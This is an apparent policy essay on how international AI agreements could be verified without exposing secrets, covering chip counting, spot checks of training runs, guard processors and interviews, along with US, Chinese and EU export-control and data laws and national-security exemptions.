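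Cases like this don't prove that secrecy was always the real obstacle, because a government that dislikes a limit can use secrecy as an excuse. Politics at home matters too. Vaynman's 2026 book argues that uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can make an agreement possible, according to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*.

AI looks hard to inspect without exposing secrets. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) argues that arms control is most difficult when outsiders cannot easily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and when the technology is widely used across the economy and the armed forces. AI fits both descriptions, so inspectors would need to look closely enough to learn a great deal about the systems they inspect.

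But AI is easier to inspect than missiles in one respect. A computer can examine a secret file, report the result and then be wiped, whereas a human inspector who visits a missile base cannot forget where it is.

### The 2001 biological weapons protocol

Concern about trade secrets, like concern about military secrets, can block an agreement. From 1995, negotiators worked on a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to declared sites, and investigations of suspected violations to the Biological Weapons Convention. The talks collapsed after the American delegate, Donald Mahley, said in July 2001 that the draft would put national security and confidential business information at risk and would do little to catch cheats.

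Drug companies had a particular reason to worry about inspections. A company may spend years developing the microbe that produces a medicine, and someone with a single swab of it can grow a copy. Model weights carry a similar risk because a thief can copy them in full.

The draft made large concessions to this objection by letting the host decide how much visitors saw during routine visits. Several European governments with large drug industries were ready to accept it. But each concession also made a visit less convincing, since a host with something to hide could claim it was a commercial secret. The United States therefore had some grounds to complain that the protocol was both too intrusive and too weak.

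When chemical weapons inspectors analyse a sample at a chemical plant, they can run the instrument in a "blinded" mode that reports only substances on an agreed list, so the plant's other products stay secret. This works because the inspectors know in advance what they are looking for. Inspecting biological facilities is harder, since a vaccine maker and a weapons maker may grow the same organism in the same kind of tank. AI falls somewhere between the two, because a limit on computation is as definite as a list of chemicals but "dangerous capability" is not.

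### The least an inspector needs to know

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that the developer describes its work truthfully, that this work follows the rules, that nobody is running undeclared work at known data centres, and that there are no hidden data centres. A cheat will choose whichever check is easiest to evade, so excellent checks on declared work achieve little if a country can hide a data centre. The study covers only activity on the scale of thousands of AI chips running for months.

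For model weights, inspectors usually need to check whether the model a company released is the one that passed a safety test. They can do this by comparing *hashes*, short strings of characters that a program computes from each model's file. Any change to the file, however small, produces a different hash, and nobody can work back from a hash to the weights, so the comparison reveals almost nothing else about the model. The safety test itself carries more risk of leaking the weights because some machine has to hold them during the test.

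An inspector might need to know whether the training data contains banned material, such as certain genetic sequences, and whether the developer really used that data. Browsing the files would expose the developer's sources and filtering, but a search program could report only the number of matches. The inspectors would also need to keep their search terms secret, because a list of the most dangerous sequences would be useful to a terrorist, and a developer that knew the terms could disguise its files.

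To check a data centre, inspectors need to know how many chips it has, what type they are and how long they ran. Baker and colleagues consider this less sensitive than information about what the chips were doing, and point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. China may disagree, because the information could reveal chips it obtained despite US export controls.

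### How soon each method could be ready

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates how long each verification method would take to design and put into use.

| Method | What inspectors would see | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register and counts | Number, type and location of chips | Under 1 year |
| Monitored gates and perimeters | Equipment going in and out | Under 2 years |
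| Limits on links between groups of chips | Network equipment, but no code | Under 1 year |
| Detailed records of training | Nothing until the developer opens them | Under 1 year |
| Re-running samples | A verdict, if the facility is secure | 1–5 years |
| Secured facility trusted by both sides | Depends on the checks run there | 1–6 years |
| Guard processors beside the chips | Whatever the agreed program reports | 2–5 years |
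| Interviews and other human sources | What employees know | Under 1 year |

These figures are rough guesses, and Scher and Thiergart say they have low confidence in most of them. They also call their assumptions "very optimistic". The figures assume political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. No government has made that kind of effort since, so the waiting times have probably not shrunk much. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still lists both cryptographic proof of training and guard processors as needing research and development.

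Most of the methods in the table that could start soon cannot show what a chip is computing, and those that could show it without exposing the code need years of work. Scher and Thiergart note that access can replace technology, because inspectors could read the code today, but developers fear giving them that access.

### Counting chips and watching the gates

In the simplest method, each government declares its AI chips, and inspectors visit to check a random sample by serial number. Cameras and guarded gates show whether anyone moves chips between visits. Inspectors learn about the building but see no model weights, data or code.

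There is a good precedent for inspecting a site without learning its secrets. From 1988, American inspectors lived outside the gates of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Magna, Utah. They checked what left the factories without needing to tour the production lines.

Hidden chips are a bigger problem than declared ones. Scher and Thiergart advise inspectors to follow chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Fewer than 20 plants make the leading chips, while a warehouse holding 5,000 of those chips looks much like any other warehouse. But millions of chips were already in use before anyone began to track them, so inspectors would have to find those by other means.

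Inspectors who count a site's chips learn what it could do, but not what it is doing. Limiting the connections between chips would narrow the possibilities, because training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange huge amounts of data, while a small group can answer users' questions in text on its own. Inspectors could have the operator divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links within each group and only slow links between groups. They would check the wiring and leave cameras in place to monitor it.

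This is probably the best near-term method for a treaty that bans large training runs. However, slow links may prevent honest operators from offering services that handle images or video. The method would also become less reliable if developers learned to train well over slow connections, and researchers are making progress on that.

### A spot check with numbers

Inspectors need more detail to verify a treaty that allows some training and forbids the rest. The developer could keep a full record of each training run, commit to that record in advance, and later let inspectors check a few parts of it. Yonadav Shavit proposed such a scheme in 2023.

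Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 chips for 100 days, or 10 million chip-days. It divides the run into 10,000 segments of 1,000 chip-days each and saves a snapshot of the weights after each one.

1. During training, the developer computes a hash of each snapshot and of the data and code used in that segment, and sends the hashes to the inspectors. They learn nothing about the model, but the developer can no longer alter its records without being found out.
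2. After training, the inspectors draw 300 segments at random.
3. The developer takes the records of those segments to a secured facility. Machines there confirm that the records match the hashes, repeat each segment from its opening snapshot, and compare the result with the closing one.
4. The facility reports whether each segment passed.

If a fraction *f* of the segments is false and the inspectors draw *n* of them, the chance that they draw at least one false segment is about

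1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With 1 per cent false and 300 drawn, this is 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or 95 per cent.

| Segments drawn | Chance if 1% are false | Chance if 0.1% are false | Share of the run repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |

Spot checks therefore catch large lies well but often miss small ones. They also take a lot of computing time. Repeating 300 segments takes 300,000 chip-days, which would occupy a facility with 3,000 chips for 100 days.

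Shorter segments would help, because the chance of detection depends on how many segments the inspectors draw, not on their length. With a million segments, the same facility could repeat 300 a day. But each snapshot of a model with a trillion weights takes at least two terabytes, so the developer would have to store two million terabytes instead of 20,000.

The calculation assumes that a false segment always fails when the facility repeats it. But even honest segments don't reproduce exactly, because chips add numbers in varying order and round them differently, so the check must allow some error. A dishonest developer could try to construct false records that fall within that allowance. Baker and colleagues list defences, such as making the developer start from random weights it did not choose, but researchers have tested them only in a few experiments. One of the best defences, putting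 the training data in random order, does not work when a model generates the examples it learns from during training, as in much of today's reinforcement learning.

### Work missing from the records

Even perfect spot checks cannot detect work that the developer left out of its records. To find it, inspectors compare the total work the chips could have done with the work in the verified records.

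Suppose the records explain 94 per cent of the 10 million chip-days. At the speed assumed in the first section, the other 600,000 chip-days come to about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the amount Belfield gives for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. A 6 per cent gap in one site's records could therefore hide the training of a model of that size.

Much larger gaps may appear even when a developer is honest. Chips often repeat calculations because that is quicker than storing the results. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a training run that needs 10<sup>25</sup> operations in theory takes 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> in practice, so a third of the chips' work would look unexplained. Baker and colleagues add that chips may run at anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 90 per cent of their peak, depending on the task. Inspectors would need a good estimate of how efficient each job should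 be, but developers regard their efficiency as a trade secret.

Several research groups are looking for ways to check chips from the outside. The simplest, which Belfield describes, is to send a puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A late answer suggests that the chip is busy, and the inspector learns nothing else.

Sensors could provide more detail. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the electric current flowing into an Nvidia H200 chip. The recordings include training hidden inside a job declared as ordinary service to users, the kind of deception inspectors would have to detect. These measurements reveal far less than code does, but they are also less conclusive. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines the limits of the approach.

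*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording fingerprints of all data that passes through the cable between a data centre and the outside world, so that inspectors can check the developer's later account against them. The method does not need a processor that both sides trust. However, it is not designed to find undeclared data centres, and inspectors would still need somewhere to analyse the declared work.

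### A facility that both sides trust

Spot checks move the secrets into the facility that repeats the work, so they are safe only if nothing can leak from it. In Baker and colleagues' design, the inspectors supply the machines and protect them from tampering, while the inspected state controls the surrounding room. The state's guards block radio signals, search people as they leave, and limit how much information goes out.

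The amount of information that inspectors can take away can be limited very tightly. Three hundred pass-or-fail results amount to 300 bits, while two terabytes of weights are 16 trillion bits. Dishonest inspectors would need more than 50 billion such inspections to smuggle out the weights in the results, so the weights are safe if the limit holds. Small secrets are harder to protect, because a single yes or no could reveal whether a developer had adopted a particular technique. The two sides would therefore have to agree on the questions beforehand.

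When a check fails, the inspectors will want to know why, and the developer may have an innocent explanation that it can prove only by revealing more of its secrets. Human investigators can follow up an odd result better than a fixed program can, but they remember what they see. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI agents might one day do this work and then have their memories wiped. Both governments would first have to trust the agents.

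They would also have to trust the chips, and China might suspect that American-designed chips had a hidden flaw that leaked its secrets. This is why the estimate for the facility is as long as six years. Scher and Thiergart think that guards, isolation and staff with little outside contact might make up for imperfect chips and allow an earlier start.

### Devices on and beside the chips

An AI chip could instead keep its own record. Some already have a feature called Confidential Computing, which runs only a program that all parties have approved and keeps the data encrypted from everyone else. The chip then signs the result to prove which program produced it. The UK AI Security Institute has used this to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. The pilot is the closest thing so far to a working example, although the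 partners were cooperating and nobody had a government's resources to break the protection.

A hostile state could probably break the security technology built into AI chips. Baker and colleagues report that researchers found 55 weaknesses in Intel's and AMD's versions in 2024 alone. Engineers cannot repair most flaws in a finished chip, so fixing them could mean replacing the hardware. Replacing four million Nvidia H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

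Some of this expense could be avoided by placing a small, secure processor next to the AI chip in a sealed case, a design known as a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. The processor records or restricts what the chip does, and disables the chip if someone opens the case. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could develop a simple version in one to two years and fit it to existing chips in about another year. Research funding has been modest, with grants of $4.1 million in 2024.

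Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that two blocs that distrust each other could each build a guard processor to the same specification. The device would lock if the two processors gave different results. This might raise the added cost from 5 per cent of the chip's price to 10 per cent.

Inspectors would also take apart one in every thousand finished devices. If someone had slipped 1,000 doctored devices into production, inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one, and with 5,000 the chance would exceed 99 per cent. These odds are reassuring about secret training runs, which need thousands of chips, but much less so about theft, because one doctored device might be enough to extract a model.

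Guard processors would also shift the dispute from secrecy to who decides which jobs may run. A device that can report a forbidden job can usually be made to stop it, and a government would hesitate to install such a device in its own data centres. Baker and colleagues propose either requiring several parties to approve any shutdown or notifying inspectors without giving them a veto. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds no prototype of a system for several parties to jointly authorise training, and no settled answer to what should happen if one of them fails to respond.

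### Interviews and whistleblowers

Interviewing employees is the simplest way to get information, and it requires no new hardware. Inspectors could ask an engineer whether the company's declaration matches what she worked on, without asking how the model works. Baker and colleagues suggest that all relevant employees visit the inspectors' office from time to time, so that a whistleblower does not stand out. The company would know the agreed questions, and its staff could tell it if an inspector went beyond them.

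Large projects are hard to keep secret because so many people work on them. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini. If 100 people knew of a violation and each had an independent 2 per cent chance of reporting it, there would be an 87 per cent chance that inspectors heard of it. With ten people, the chance would be 18 per cent. Real employees don't decide independently, and a determined government would choose loyal ones and watch them closely. Automation makes a report even less likely, because a company that uses AI to write its code needs fewer people who know what the code is for.

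Interviews are still useful because they support the other methods. Anyone who wants to tamper with sensors, divert chips or falsify records needs help, and each helper might talk. Intelligence agencies, the last of Baker and colleagues' six layers, exploit the same weakness without the inspected state's permission.

### A demonstration that could settle the dispute

Inspectors could count chips and restrict their connections without learning how a model works, so secrecy is a poor reason to refuse these measures. But nobody has yet shown that inspectors could check the content of a hostile government's training run without endangering its secrets.

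The United States and the Soviet Union once settled a similar question by experiment. They had signed treaties in 1974 and 1976 that limited the size of underground nuclear explosions, but could not agree on how to measure them. In 1988, each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site. The treaties took effect in 1990 with new inspection rules, which let the testing side fit a device to stop the measuring cables from picking up details of the weapon.

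Two governments could test AI inspections at a site with a few thousand chips, using a model built for the test so that no real secret was at risk. In randomly chosen weeks, the operator's best specialists would hide a forbidden training run of an agreed size. The inspectors would have to identify those weeks without raising many false alarms in the others. The operator would also plant a secret in the model's weights, and specialists on the inspectors' side would try to extract it. The governments would then swap the roles of operator and inspector.

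The two sides could learn a good deal about detection from twenty hidden runs. If inspectors caught 18, they would very probably have the two-thirds chance of detection that the earlier example required. Leaks are much harder to rule out by trial. The imaginary Leader stood to gain from a treaty if only 0.2 per cent of inspections caused a leak. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate was below 0.2 per cent, the two sides would need about 1,500 trials without a leak. Confidence that leaks are this rare has to come mainly from the design, such as a facility that physically cannot send out more than a few hundred answers, and from letting each government's experts try to break it.

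A separate exercise would test whether inspectors could detect hidden data centres. One government would remove some chips from its declared sites, and the inspectors would try to discover that they were missing. Britain and France could run these tests first, but success between allies would not persuade the United States or China, whose own engineers would have to attack the system. Neither country would have to expose a real model, so a refusal to take part would suggest that it was worried less about its secrets than about its freedom to decide or its competitive position in AI.

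## Export-control and data laws that stop weights and data from being shared

Even if two governments agreed that inspectors could safely examine a real model, the company that owned it might break the law by giving them access. Export-control laws restrict who may receive sensitive technology, and data laws restrict where personal and official information may be sent. Few of these laws make an exception for international AI inspectors, because there are no such inspectors yet.

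### What American law treats as an export

The main American rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. They cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. "Technology" here means information needed to develop, produce or use something, such as a chip design. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, the recipient and the intended use. BIS keeps a list of sensitive items, and anything not on it can usually go to most countries without a licence.

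BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* counts sending an item out of the United States as an export. It also counts releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, which is called a deemed export. This covers source code, the version of a program that people write and read, but not object code, the version that machines run.

Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, a company can release technology or source code without handing over a file, either in conversation or by allowing an inspection that reveals it. Counting racks of chips would probably not be a release, because it teaches an inspector almost nothing about how to make the chips. If an engineer told the inspector how the company designs its own chips, that could well be a release.

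Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains that the export rules classify a person by their most recent citizenship or permanent residency. The separate rules on arms exports consider every citizenship the person has held. American citizens and permanent residents are not foreign persons, wherever they were born.

The U.S. export-control statute, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, defines "foreign person" to include international organizations as well as foreign governments. The UN is therefore a foreign person even though its headquarters are in New York. A company may show controlled technology to an American citizen in the United States, but if she receives it as a UN official, the company is arguably releasing it to the UN.

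### The control on model weights, from 2025 to 2026

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have imposed the first export controls on model weights, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025). The rule covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training had taken more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations (Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025)). The first section's example of training on 100,000 chips for 100 days would have used three and a half times that many operations.

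The threshold could also rise. The rule, as reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), exempts any model trained with less computation than is needed to match the best model whose weights are already public. BIS saw little point in restricting weights when anyone could download an equally good model. If a Chinese company had published the weights of a model that took 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to match, American companies could have freely exported closed models trained with less.

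Above the threshold, a developer needed a licence to send weights to any country. An exception covered recipients headquartered in the United States or 18 partner countries, if they stored the weights securely. BIS would normally refuse licences for everyone else, including recipients based in China, Brazil, Austria or Switzerland. Read literally, the rule would have made it hard for an AI agency in Vienna, where the IAEA is based, to obtain an American model. An agency in The Hague, where the chemical weapons inspectorate is based, could have qualified for the exception.

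Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officers not to enforce it. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gives two reasons: the rule would have burdened American companies, and it offended dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. Neither reason concerns inspection. The text remained in the regulations, unenforced, until a new rule removed the entry for model weights on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

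The control list currently has no entry for model weights, so a developer could probably send them to a tester in most countries without a licence, unless other rules forbid the recipient or the purpose. But BIS can still tell a single company by letter that it needs a licence, as it told Nvidia in 2022 about chips for China. In June 2026, while the weights control was suspended, the administration still moved to block non-US residents from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. After that, a cautious company would ask the US government before giving a foreign tester anything.

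Removing the entry also reopened the question of whether weights count as technology or as something closer to object code. The 2025 rule classed them as technology, so showing them to a foreign national in the United States would have been a deemed export. If they are closer to object code, showing them would not be a deemed export. BIS could settle the question with brief guidance.

### Chips in overseas data centres

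The rule of 19 November 2026 is mainly about chips. For years, Chinese companies could use data centres in third countries to rent American chips that they could not legally import. BIS (2026) says the new rule brings remote access into line with the existing limits on shipping. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo.

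"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that work together as one system count as one data centre. Data centres that already supplied Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

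This could obstruct one of the more promising methods of verification. If the secured facility in the last section's spot-check example used 3,000 H100s, its computing power would be about four times the limit. If it checked a Chinese company's run, BIS might well decide that it was providing computing power "to or for" that company. The facility would exist to let other countries supervise Chinese AI, but the rule, as Morrison Foerster describes it, does not distinguish that from helping China build AI.

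Basing an international agency in a neutral country would not necessarily help, because the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where BIS fears that buyers will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements, but an international agency would not qualify.

### The American rule on bulk personal data

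Training data is subject to another American rule, which the Justice Department began to enforce in April 2025. It bans or restricts deals that would give China, Russia and four other "countries of concern" access to large amounts of sensitive data about Americans, even if the data is encrypted or stripped of names. The thresholds include more than 100 people for genomic data, more than 10,000 for health or financial data, and more than 100,000 for combinations of ordinary identifiers, such as names linked to device numbers.

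A large training set could easily exceed these numbers, especially if it included medical records or users' conversations. But the rule is aimed at commercial dealings such as sales, employment and investment, and an inspection that nobody pays for may not count as one. Whether the rule covers a person also depends on where they live and whom they work for, not just their citizenship. A Chinese citizen who lives in Geneva and works for an international agency would not automatically be covered, but one on loan from a ministry in Beijing would. The rule exempts the US government's official business and some transfers under international agreements, so a treaty could give inspectors access.

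### China's approvals

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign judicial or law-enforcement body without the Chinese authorities' approval. A company that does so can be fined up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) and lose its business licence. Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law, which took effect two months later, repeats the ban for personal data.

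It is unclear whether an international AI agency would be a "foreign judicial or law-enforcement body". An agency that only published test results probably would not be, while one that could order a company to stop training might be. Even then, the law would only bar a company from cooperating without the approval of Chinese officials, who can grant requests under a treaty or on the basis of equality and reciprocity.

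Other rules apply no matter who requests the data. A company must pass a government security assessment before it sends abroad any data that officials class as "important", or the personal data of more than a million people in a year. The threshold falls to 10,000 people for sensitive data such as medical records. Operators of critical infrastructure must also store personal and important data in China, a requirement known as data localization. However, the Personal Information Protection Law lets the terms of a treaty govern transfers of personal data abroad, so inspectors could get easier access if China agreed to a treaty that allowed it.

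China's state-secrets law is harder to plan for. It covers science and technology as well as defence, and a revision in force since May 2024 also requires officials to protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could do harm if leaked. Neither category is clearly defined, so an engineer at a Chinese AI company could not be sure which of an inspector's questions were safe to answer. Interviews might therefore be harder to arrange in China than computerised tests.

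On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology already published in open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get a simpler licence. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry expects most AI technology to remain freely exportable and says one of its aims is to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

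Like the abandoned American rule, the draft restricts copies of the most advanced closed models, exempts published models, and lets foreigners send questions to a model. If both governments already tolerate foreign questions but consider copies dangerous, they could start from that distinction when negotiating what testers may do.

### Personal data and trade secrets in the EU

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts transfers of personal data to international organizations and to countries outside the Union. The European Commission can allow transfers by declaring that a recipient protects data adequately. It first did this for an international organization in July 2025, when it approved the European Patent Organisation, which has its headquarters in Munich but is not subject to EU law. An international AI agency would probably need a similar decision, or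 a binding agreement with equivalent safeguards, to receive personal data from the EU, even if it were based in Europe.

The GDPR is stricter than American export law about remote access. In May 2025 Ireland's data protection regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China could view European users' data on servers elsewhere. If a tester in Geneva browsed a training set stored in Dublin, that would also count as a transfer, even if she saved nothing.

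Model weights may be personal data too. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. Whether it counts as anonymous depends on how likely someone is to be able to extract the data. A developer that wanted to send weights to an international tester might first have to show that its model had not memorised people's details, or find a legal basis for the transfer.

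EU law protects information as a trade secret if it is valuable because it is secret and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. This does not prevent a company from disclosing secrets to public authorities when other legislation requires it. The limits on what those authorities may then share are a bigger obstacle. Under the AI Act, the Commission and national regulators must keep what they learn confidential, but may share it with regulators in other countries that have signed suitable confidentiality arrangements. The provision does not mention international organizations, so the Commission could evaluate a model and still lack a clear right to pass the details to a global agency.

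### One model and three testers

Suppose an international body in Geneva wants to test a California company's unreleased closed model. It sends three staff members who live in Geneva, one an American citizen, one Chinese and one Brazilian. The table shows what they would need under the American rules in force in December 2026.

| Request | US export licence | Other permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Send the model questions from Geneva | Usually none for any of the three | The company's consent |
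| Work at the company's offices | None for the American as an individual; for the other two, a licence for any technology or source code that needs one for China or Brazil | The company's consent, and visas for the Chinese and Brazilian testers |
| Take a copy of the weights to Geneva | Probably none, unless BIS has told the company to apply or other rules bar a recipient or use | The company's consent, and possibly a legal basis under the GDPR |

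Remote questions are the easiest request to grant because BIS has held for years that a company that lets foreigners use software on an American server is not exporting it, provided they cannot download the software and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). The November rule narrows this position for computing power but does not abolish it.

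The condition about controlled technology matters most in the tests that governments care about most. To find out whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, testers ask it how to make one. Methods for producing dangerous pathogens are on the control list unless they are already public. The test would break the rule only if the model answered with a new and workable method. The company would then have exported controlled technology to Geneva, and the Chinese and Brazilian testers' access to the answer could require further licences. The team could avoid this if an American in the United States read the answers, or a program graded them, and the team received only the scores.

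At the company's offices, the American could see controlled technology herself, but could not share it with her two colleagues without the licences they would need. In practice, the company might limit all three to the access allowed to the most restricted member, which would be simpler than policing their conversations. Adding one tester from a rival country could therefore reduce what everyone sees.

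Under the AI Diffusion Rule in 2025, BIS would normally have refused the request for a copy of the weights because the body's headquarters were in Switzerland. The control list no longer gives BIS grounds to refuse, though the June order against Anthropic suggests that the administration would find another way to block the request.

If the model belonged to a company in Hangzhou, the American and Brazilian testers would be the foreigners. China's draft would let them send questions from Geneva. They would probably need an export licence to take the weights away if the model used a listed technology. On-site work could require one too, since China's export-control law also covers handing controlled items to foreigners inside the country. The company would have to check each document they requested against the rules on state secrets, important data and personal data. The Chinese tester would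 face these obstacles too, because they would be collecting information for an outside organization.

### Exceptions, immunities and tests that leave everything in place

The United States has already solved much of this problem for chemical weapons. eCFR's *§ 740.11 Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention* sets out a licence exception for the convention's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). It covers technology that foreign inspectors learn about by looking at American equipment or talking to staff, and the later use of that knowledge abroad. The exception applies only if the inspectorate strictly protects confidential business information, and it does not cover samples collected in the United States.

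An AI version could follow this closely. Inspectors could observe, ask questions and run tests without individual licences, while the weights, like the chemical samples, stayed in the country. The parallel exception for the IAEA would be a worse template because it covers only the goods and software that the agency receives for its work, not technology that its inspectors learn about on a visit.

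Two other parts of the same regulation are of limited use. One lets exporters supply "cooperating governments", mostly American allies, but the UN does not qualify because some of its member governments are not on the list. The other lets a US agency send items abroad to carry out a programme with an international organization, if the programme is authorised by law and under the president's control. CAISI could perhaps use this to take part in joint tests, but it could not send items for a company just so that the company could avoid applying for a licence.

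Treaty immunities can protect what an international agency already holds, but they don't oblige a company to hand anything over or exempt it from needing a licence. Under a 1946 convention, the UN's archives are inviolable and national authorities may not search its premises. Similar protection for an AI agency would stop a host government from seizing a model or a test report, which would reassure the country that had supplied it. But immunity can also leave a company without compensation for leaks. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, the OPCW is not liable if its staff leak confidential information. To give the agency access, a treaty would have to require states to admit inspectors and to change any domestic law that prevents it.

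The third remedy is to send as little as possible across borders. Testers could run their questions on the developer's own machines, or national institutes could run an agreed set of tests and exchange the scores. With suitable safeguards against leaks, no weights, code or personal data would leave the country, and most of the laws in this section would not apply. The tests would still have to cross borders, though, and a set of questions about making pathogens can be sensitive too. This remedy also does not help when inspectors need to retrain a model, unless the developer lets them do so on its premises.

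### Whether the laws cause the resistance

In the United States and China, these laws mostly reflect the governments' resistance to oversight. The American executive can write an exception for inspectors without waiting for Congress. BIS put its November rule into force on the day it was published, and could do the same for an exception. It made an exception for chemical weapons inspectors because the United States had already joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Chinese officials likewise decide whether to allow transfers of data to foreign authorities that China's laws otherwise ban.

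American law already lets an international body send questions remotely to an unreleased model if the developer agrees, and China's draft would allow this too. Yet neither government has offered to require such tests, which also suggests that the law is not the main obstacle. If it were, one would expect them to be more willing to accept the oversight it permits.

The laws still have some effect of their own. A wilful violation of American export controls can bring 20 years in prison, so a company's lawyers will advise refusing an unusual request even when the rules probably allow it. In China, separate agencies handle data, technology exports and state secrets, and any of them could delay an inspection the foreign ministry had promised. The laws also let a government that dislikes oversight refuse through a licensing office, which is less embarrassing than rejecting a treaty.

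Europe offers the clearest example of law restraining governments that want to cooperate. The European Commission twice approved arrangements for sending personal data to the United States, and the EU's Court of Justice struck down both, in 2015 and 2020, because American intelligence agencies had too much access to the data. Ministers cannot waive such a judgment for the sake of an AI treaty. But these rulings concern personal data, which testers seldom need to find out what a model can do.

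## Exemptions for military and classified AI

Governments have exempted their own armed forces and intelligence services from the rules they have written for AI. Lawyers call such an exemption a national-security carve-out. Governments could also write exceptions for AI inspectors into their export and data laws.

### The wording of the exemptions

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, does not affect member states' powers over national security, even when they entrust the work to a private company. It also exempts AI systems that people sell or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The word "exclusively" keeps this second exemption fairly narrow. *Recital 24* of the Act's preamble, published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that a company selling one system to both armies and hospitals must comply with the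 Act, although the army's own use stays exempt.

The European Commission's original 2021 proposal for the AI Act exempted only systems for exclusively military purposes. Member states' governments added exemptions for defence and national security during the negotiations, with France among the strongest supporters, and the European Parliament accepted them in the final talks of December 2023. The Act's preamble argues that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and that public international law is better suited to regulating military AI.

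The EU's Court of Justice has taken a narrower view of what national security exempts. According to Vogiatzoglou's *The AI Act National Security Exception*, the Court applies EU law whenever a government's security measures impose duties on private companies. The AI Act, by contrast, exempts national security work whether a ministry or a contractor does it. The paper concludes that this exemption contradicts the earlier case law and that a future ruling could reconcile the two. Such a ruling would matter for frontier models because private companies build nearly all of them.

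The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, went further in its 2024 convention on AI. Article 3, in the Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy* (2024), contains three exemptions:

- *National security* (paragraph 2): a state need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that they comply with international law and respect democratic institutions.
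- *Research* (paragraph 3): the convention does not cover systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
- *Defence* (paragraph 4): matters of national defence are outside the convention altogether, with no conditions.

The organisation's founding statute already excludes national defence (European Commission, 2025), so nobody had to ask for the defence clause. It is less clear who first proposed the national-security clause, because the states did most of the drafting in closed sessions. EU governments were writing a similar exemption into the AI Act at the time. The United States, which took part as an observer, also wanted a narrow treaty and signed the final text in September 2024.

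*Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (Opinio Juris, 2024) calls the national-security clause a "blanket exemption". That is slightly unfair, because the clause requires states to comply with international law, but the convention doesn't assign anyone to check whether they do. During the negotiations, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2023) pointed out that older human-rights treaties already let states restrict rights for national security. Under those treaties, however, the restriction must be clearly set out in law, necessary and proportionate, and a government may have to defend it in court.

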